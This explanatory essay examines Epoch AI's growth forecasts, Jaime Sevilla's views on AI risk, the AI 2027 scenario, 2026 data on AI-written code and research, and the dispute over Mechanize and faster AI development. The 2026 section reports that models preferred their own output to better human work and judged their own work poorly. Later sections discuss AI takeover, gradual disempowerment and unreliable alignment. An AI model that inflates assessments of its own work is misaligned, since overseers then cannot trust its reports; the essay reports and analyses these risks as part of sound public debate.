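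GATE also lets AI replace physical labour without robots, as Epoch AI acknowledged when it announced the model, and it ignores shortages of training data. But it also leaves out all technological progress outside AI, which makes its predicted growth too low. Epoch AI tells users to trust the model's general lessons much more than its numbers. GATE is best used to see which assumptions matter, and it can't support a date such as 2045.

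Most economists expect far less growth than Sevilla does, even from very capable AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked them about a 2030 in which AI works at the level of highly competent chief executives and robots outperform people in homes and factories. They gave this scenario a 14% chance, and their median forecast for growth in it was about 3.5% a year, while Sevilla expects 10% before such robots arrive.

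Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks in ten years, the supply of digital workers is unlimited, and displaced workers move to the other half. Under GATE's equations, output triples, growing 12% a year, even with no new ordinary capital. If tasks depend on each other as strongly as GATE allows, growth is still between 5% and 6%. An economist who expects 3.5% must therefore think that tasks depend on each other even more strongly or, more plausibly, that employers will hand over far fewer tasks than AI could do.

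### Digital workers, robots and profits

In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025, Sevilla and two colleagues estimated how large a digital workforce already existed. They put GPT-5's output at 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million people. But GPT-5 needs between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of programming, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million people.

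Combining the two methods gave an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The count covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, so it does not mean OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. Seven million is also just 0.2% of the world's workforce, too few for explosive growth even if the AI could do every task. The number matters more for AI research, because the leading AI companies together employ only around 10,000 people.

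Cost is a stronger reason to expect change. An hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, and GPT-5 could do the same work for $1 to $10. The gap has probably widened since. Luke Emberson and David Roodman calculated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

Robots don't get cheaper like this. *How fast could robot production scale up*, by Denain and Rivière, points out that companies can copy software almost instantly, but manufacturers have to build each robot from physical parts. At the podcast's figure of $100,000 each, a million robots would cost $100 billion. The podcast may have overstated the difficulty, though, because it put world car production at 100,000 a year. The actual figure is around 90 million vehicles, so industry already builds complicated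 machines on roughly the scale that the 2038 forecast needs.

All of this requires AI companies to keep raising money. In January 2026 Sevilla, Hannah Petrovic and Anson Ho used GPT-5 as a test case in Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* They concluded that OpenAI probably earned more from GPT-5 than it cost to run, but not enough to repay the research behind it before newer models replaced it. Such a company can keep growing only while investors expect later models to earn much more. GATE leaves out profits, yet weak profits are therefore one of the likelier reasons for Sevilla's slower scenarios.

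### Who would get the income

That same month Sevilla posted his approval of *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Trammell had been a guest on Epoch's podcast the previous October. The essay revisits the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate without limit unless wars or taxes break it up. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past but will be right about a future with human-level AI and robots.

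The difference depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income changes in proportion to (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ), where K/L is the amount of capital per worker. If capital starts with 35% of income and capital per worker doubles, its share falls to 25% when σ is 0.6, because machines have become plentiful relative to the people needed to run them. When σ is 2, its share rises to 43%.

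Most estimates for the past put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below 1, so saving by the rich has tended to raise wages. A robot that can do any job changes this, because a factory owner can buy more labour just as he buys more machines. Nobody will pay a person much more than the robot costs, so the limit on wages falls as robots get cheaper. Wages are spread much more evenly than wealth, so a fall in labour's share of income raises inequality. Like Piketty, Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital.

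The argument holds only if machines can replace people at practically every task, and GATE shows why. Its digital workers replace people perfectly within an automated task, but people doing the remaining tasks become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. Wages could therefore rise for years and then collapse when the last important tasks are automated. GATE doesn't calculate wages, so this is an inference from its equations, but it means a healthy labour share in the 2030s would not refute the essay.

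The technology analyst Ben Thompson replied to the essay that people will still want things from other people, which would preserve paid work even if machines could do it. This is a serious objection, but it would protect the labour share only if people spent a large part of their income on such things. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the essay assumes human owners will stay safely in control of AI that does everything. On that view, the distribution of wealth among people would be a smaller problem than losing control of AI.

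### Earlier dates, and slower ones

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, has superhuman AI arriving within three years. In their argument, AI only has to be able to do AI research to get there, not drive lorries or run hospitals. That research happens on computers, in companies eager to automate it. Each improvement makes the AI researchers better and more numerous, so they find the next one sooner. By October 2027 in the scenario, one company has 330,000 superhuman AI researchers thinking 57 times as fast as people. Superhuman AI then helps to build robots and automate the rest of the economy.

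Kokotajlo and his co-authors said at publication that their median dates for AGI were somewhat later than 2027. In mid-2025 Kokotajlo said his own expected date had slipped by about a year over the previous year, and he gave even odds of AGI by the end of 2028. That is still much earlier than any date Sevilla has suggested.

Sevilla's main reply is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips. He told Filan that he had heard of labs holding back on hiring because each new researcher would use up scarce compute. If so, a million AI researchers would mostly add more ideas than labs could test. They would also choose better experiments, which Sevilla expects to bring a real but moderate speed-up. He also expects algorithms to improve more slowly once growth in compute slows after 2030.

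He could be wrong about this. One of the speakers on the podcast said that if progress in algorithms turns out not to need large experiments, the ending of *AI 2027* "looks basically correct".

The two sides mostly share their data. Sevilla wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2025 that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, rely heavily on Epoch's work, though he disagrees with their perspectives. Sevilla and Kokotajlo disagree about how much progress an extra researcher can make with a fixed amount of compute, which Epoch's projections of how much compute researchers will have don't show.

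In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree with both. They accept that AI is transformative, that it will keep improving quickly and that it may automate AI research. But they expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Employers using AI must likewise decide who checks the work and who is liable for mistakes, even if the model improves. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

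Sevilla and Edelman thought AI would spread faster than older technologies, since hundreds of millions of people already had ChatGPT and AI could help install itself. Sevilla was more cautious. He expected engineers to keep reviewing AI's code because companies would be nervous about software that nobody understood, while Edelman thought customers would just buy the cheaper product.

### What happened in 2026

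The coding forecast for 2030 has already largely come true at Anthropic. Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company added in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work, as Sevilla had predicted.

Anthropic's figures for research itself support *AI 2027* more strongly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If growth like that continued for another year, human researchers would lead little of the work. But the estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, and there is reason to doubt how well models judge their own work.

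The reason comes from Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), in which Epoch's staff gave six models tasks from their own jobs and marked the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

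Epoch's test was small and covered one unusual employer. Its result still fits the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe, since models from the same year were settling famous problems in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It also suggests that Sevilla was right to expect a long tail of cognitive tasks to remain after coding was automated.

Google DeepMind's experience at first pointed towards Sevilla's bottleneck. In October 2026 the company reported that AI wrote most of its production code, yet its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company credited its newest model's unusually good results to more compute and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said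 in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The October report deserves more weight because it gave measurements, but at the current pace of AI progress the situation could have changed within a month.

Outside the AI companies, AI use is spreading quickly, but not deeply. Epoch AI found in 2026 that about one in five US workers delegates to AI some tasks that would otherwise go to other people. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) described an OpenAI study of the workers most exposed to automation, such as bookkeepers and data-entry clerks. These workers used AI for three times as many of their relevant tasks as less exposed workers did, but still for only a fraction of the tasks it could theoretically do.

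Kapoor and colleagues would predict that gap, but it can close quickly where an employer wants it to. Until August 2025, OpenAI's agent, Codex, accounted for less than 10% of the average OpenAI employee's AI use, measured in tokens. Codex has since become the main AI tool in every department, including legal and recruiting, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. Other employers will probably take longer, because OpenAI makes the product and has a strong incentive to use it.

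## The dispute over whether AI should be developed faster

In April 2025 three Epoch researchers, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, launched Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy. Epoch's X account reposted the news and wished them well. Some people who worry about AI had considered Epoch an ally, and many of them were angry. Sevilla was staying at Epoch, but critics also criticized him after he posted a list of his beliefs about AI risk soon after the launch.

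Mechanize makes simulated workplaces where AI models practise office work, such as using a computer, coordinating with others and coping with interruptions. The models learn by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task. Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize* (2025) quotes the founders' estimate that their market is worth about $60 trillion a year, the total earnings of the world's workers. Mechanize's investors included Nat Friedman, who had funded the FrontierMath pilot, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

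Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*, reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. The researcher Jan Kulveit objected more specifically that automating the economy as soon as possible, with no answer to gradual disempowerment, was as unwise as rushing to build superintelligence with no plan for controlling it. Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence step by step as AI takes over economic and political roles. It is one of the two dangers that worry Sevilla most.

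### What Sevilla said he believes

After forecasting near-full automation by 2045, Sevilla wrote that he was not very concerned about a violent takeover by AI, but was concerned about gradual disempowerment and about a few people gaining too much power. He put the probability that AI ends up "net bad for humans" at 15%. That includes outcomes in which AI does more harm than good but humanity survives and stays in charge, so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. One of his critics put the chance of a catastrophe at two in three if AI companies followed their current plans.

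He also doubted that anyone would robustly achieve alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. This is in tension with his lack of worry about a takeover, since the usual argument for a takeover starts from AI that is very capable and not reliably aligned. He doesn't explain in the list why he rejects the rest of that argument. He may expect many competing systems to develop slowly enough that none could seize power alone.

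Poorly aligned AI could be dangerous in an automated economy even without violence. A forum commenter argued that people mostly trade with rather than rob one another partly because they value one another's work. Once machines do all the work, the machines or whoever controls them might gain more by taking people's land and savings than by trading with those people. If this is right, full automation brings on the danger that Sevilla fears, and automating sooner leaves less time to prepare for it.

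Sevilla wanted to counter concentrated power by treating AI as a general-purpose technology, with many developers and gradual adoption. He therefore opposed treating it like military technology and opposed export controls, such as the US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. He thought AI would go worse if a small group controlled it as a strategic asset.

Epoch's research provides an argument for the controls. If training compute drives much of AI progress, a government can slow a rival by denying it chips. But whether slowing China would spread or concentrate power depends on who would otherwise lead. Controls help a handful of American companies stay ahead, which is the outcome Sevilla fears, while a China with equal access to chips might concentrate power in its own government. Sevilla's list did not address that possibility.

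The list ended with support for faster AI development, "so we can benefit earlier from it." He had already posted in January 2025 that slowing AI down would be a mistake. That same month he wrote elsewhere that he took AI risks seriously and thought them worth preparing for. The two statements are compatible, but people who saw only one of them could form very different ideas of what he wanted.

### The hundred-year wait

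Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, questioned him about the list. Sevilla replied that he "selfishly" cared about himself, his friends and his family benefiting from AI. For some of his older relatives, he wrote, it might matter a great deal whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20. He would accept some extra risk for this, but not an unlimited amount.

He then said he would refuse to wait 100 years for AI even if the wait cut the risk of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%, but would seriously consider waiting if it cut the risk a hundredfold, to 0.15%. He added that he didn't think anyone was likely to face such a choice.

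Almost everyone alive today would die during the wait. A person who cared only about people alive now would therefore refuse both deals, even if waiting removed the risk completely. Since Sevilla would consider the second deal, he must give future people some weight.

If good AI is worth the same to everyone who lives to see it, and a bad outcome takes this benefit away from everyone, then waiting deprives today's 8 billion people of an 85% chance of the benefit and raises the chance by 14 percentage points for everyone who lives afterwards. The loss and the gain are equal if about 50 billion people live afterwards, which is just under four centuries of births at today's rate. Someone who counted future people equally and expected humanity to last much longer than that would take the first deal. Sevilla refused it, so he must either count future people for much less or expect a bad outcome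 to be milder or more temporary than this calculation assumes.

His answers don't support a precise exchange rate between generations. The first deal removes 14 percentage points of risk and the second removes 14.85, so a strict calculation would treat them almost alike. He probably thought of 0.15% as close to safe and 1% as still a real danger.

### Shorter pauses, and what they would achieve

Few people propose waiting a century, and over a shorter period the difference in values matters less. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Even if AI would have saved all of them, a ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 7.5% of people alive today. Assuming a bad outcome would kill everyone, the delay would benefit the present generation as a whole if it cut the risk by more than about 7 percentage points, roughly half of Sevilla's 15%.

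The threshold depends heavily on age. A 40-year-old in a rich country has a few per cent chance of dying within ten years, so a much smaller cut in the risk would justify the delay. The cut would have to be far larger for an 80-year-old, who has roughly even odds of dying in that time. Sevilla was thinking of his older relatives, for whom the threshold is higher.

A forum commenter reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. The commenter argued that for anyone who isn't old or ill, a pause of 2 to 20 years is worth it even on selfish grounds if it makes disaster a few percentage points less likely. The dispute is then mainly over the factual question of whether a pause would reduce the risk that much. Waiting only delays the benefits if the risk is 15% at any speed, but it could save more people than would die because of the delay if researchers would use the extra years to make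 AI safer.

Barnett took the first view in a reply to Chris Leong, who had criticised Mechanize on the Effective Altruism Forum. Barnett argued that faster AI would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, and that nobody could predict long-term harms from the extra speed that would outweigh those benefits. He also doubted that automating software engineering would set off runaway improvement in AI. Leong asked whether Barnett was confident enough of this to "bet the house on it", and why a field moving so fast needed to go faster. But Leong granted that if AI were still far off, there might be a case for speeding it up so that it arrived before a biological catastrophe.

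Mowshowitz thought the argument depended on when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive. The Mechanize founders did not expect it before about 2045. If they are right, he wrote, automating ordinary work could be a good way to get useful things from AI sooner. If superintelligence is close, automating that work leaves less time before it arrives and makes a good outcome less likely. He strongly disagreed with their dates but could see why people who believed them would start such a company.

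The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complained that their critics had no single standard argument to answer. A forum reader objected that they seemed to want such an argument to provide empirical evidence. Observations can't yet settle whether a future superintelligence would be dangerous, so requiring empirical evidence favours whichever side doesn't have to prove its case.

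Some critics thought the facts hardly mattered. One wrote that supporting faster AI was very hard to justify even if the risk were one in a million, unless people not yet born counted for almost nothing. Another commenter pointed out that advanced AI might reduce other threats to humanity, and the critic conceded the point. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind rejected the moral premise, a disagreement that would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast. He said he cared about the future but didn't think present concerns were negligible by comparison.

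### Whether he should be impartial

Much of the anger came from people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and gives equal weight to people's interests wherever and whenever they live. They were disappointed that Sevilla put his own family first. He replied that he was frustrated at being expected to pretend otherwise. He wrote that most people care more about those they love, and that this doesn't stop them from caring about the wider world. A defender added that few effective altruists are completely impartial themselves.

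One commenter limited the criticism to Sevilla's professional role, arguing that a politician may love her mother more than other people's mothers but shouldn't favour her when voting on a law. The commenter suggested that working on AI can likewise impose risks on people who never agreed to them.

A defender replied that Epoch can't speed up AI for Sevilla's relatives alone, and that they would benefit only as everyone else alive would, just as a politician's children benefit when she improves the country. The critic answered that people over about 50 have more reason to gamble on fast AI than younger people do, so someone who thinks first of older relatives is in effect favouring that age group.

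The critic is right about the incentive, but it would matter most if Sevilla could set the pace of AI, which he can't. He also wrote that he shouldn't make such a decision unilaterally. He can influence what Epoch chooses to research, though, and his preference for speed could affect that choice even if every published number were correct.

### Whether reducing risk motivates him

Other critics said that Sevilla's work had little to do with reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). They cited his statement that he wouldn't endanger his family and the present generation for a small reduction in the chance of AI going very badly.

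The DeepMind researcher replied that a person can care about several things at once. Few people would kill themselves to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million, but this doesn't show that they are indifferent to it. Another defender noted that many people count gradual disempowerment as an existential risk, and Sevilla had named it as a main concern. On that reading, he takes existential risk seriously but disagrees about which form is likely.

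These replies don't fully answer the sceptics' narrower point that caring about a risk is different from choosing a job to reduce it. Sevilla's own account falls somewhere between the two. He said he had co-founded Epoch to get evidence on AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. In January he still called clarity about the risks a large part of his motivation. In April he wrote that he had turned down chances to join major AI companies because he thought Epoch did more good. One commenter suggested that Sevilla simply thinks it helps when people are better informed about something so important, and has no detailed theory of how this lowers the risk.

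### What Epoch owed its funders

Critics of Epoch itself said that people had funded and trusted it because they believed it was a safety organisation. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that its staff had clearly presented safety as a priority, and quoted Sevilla's January statement about taking AI risks seriously. Tao Lin, who had known the three founders for years, disagreed. He wrote that they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster AI, so he didn't feel betrayed.

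One commenter noted that Epoch had been raising money in early 2023 to cover its work until September 2025. If its views had changed since then, it might still have been spending money from donors who would not have supported its new views. The commenter wondered whether Epoch should return the remaining money, but conceded that donors had arguably received the research they paid for. Epoch had described its core mission that January as helping the AI community and the public understand and measure what AI can do. A safety funder might value that work without sharing the staff's opinions.

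Leong worried about the effect on forecasting. He argued that institutes like Epoch need to hire people with varied opinions to counter bias and to get information from outsiders, and that both become harder if employees may later use what they learn to speed up AI. He wanted such institutes to hire more carefully. One commenter replied that an institute that hired only people who fear AI and expect it soon would just publish the views it had selected for. Leong said he hadn't proposed that, and another commenter pointed out that some people expect AI to arrive late and still don't want to speed it up.

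Money makes the problem harder because, as one commenter noted, optimists about AI can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic, while pessimists have fewer such offers. Dyos said that Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay at Epoch for about another month after announcing their company, so for a time two of Epoch's researchers had a direct stake in faster automation. The critics did not identify any Epoch result that these incentives had distorted.

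Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised the problem that benchmarks, which help outsiders see dangerous abilities coming, also show AI companies what to improve. That would be true even if Epoch's staff had no such interests. He found it jarring that people who had built their reputations on public-interest testing were now using those reputations to speed AI up.

A commenter read Sevilla's list as a description of Epoch's company culture. Sevilla replied that his opinions were not those of Epoch or its employees, who disagreed among themselves, and that he wanted Epoch's work to be useful to people who rejected his views. His best evidence was that *AI 2027* relied on Epoch's data to reach conclusions he didn't share.

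Leong had expected Epoch to find it harder to raise money from funders concerned about existential risk. But Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), its largest such funder, was still backing it in October 2026, a year and a half after Sevilla's list.
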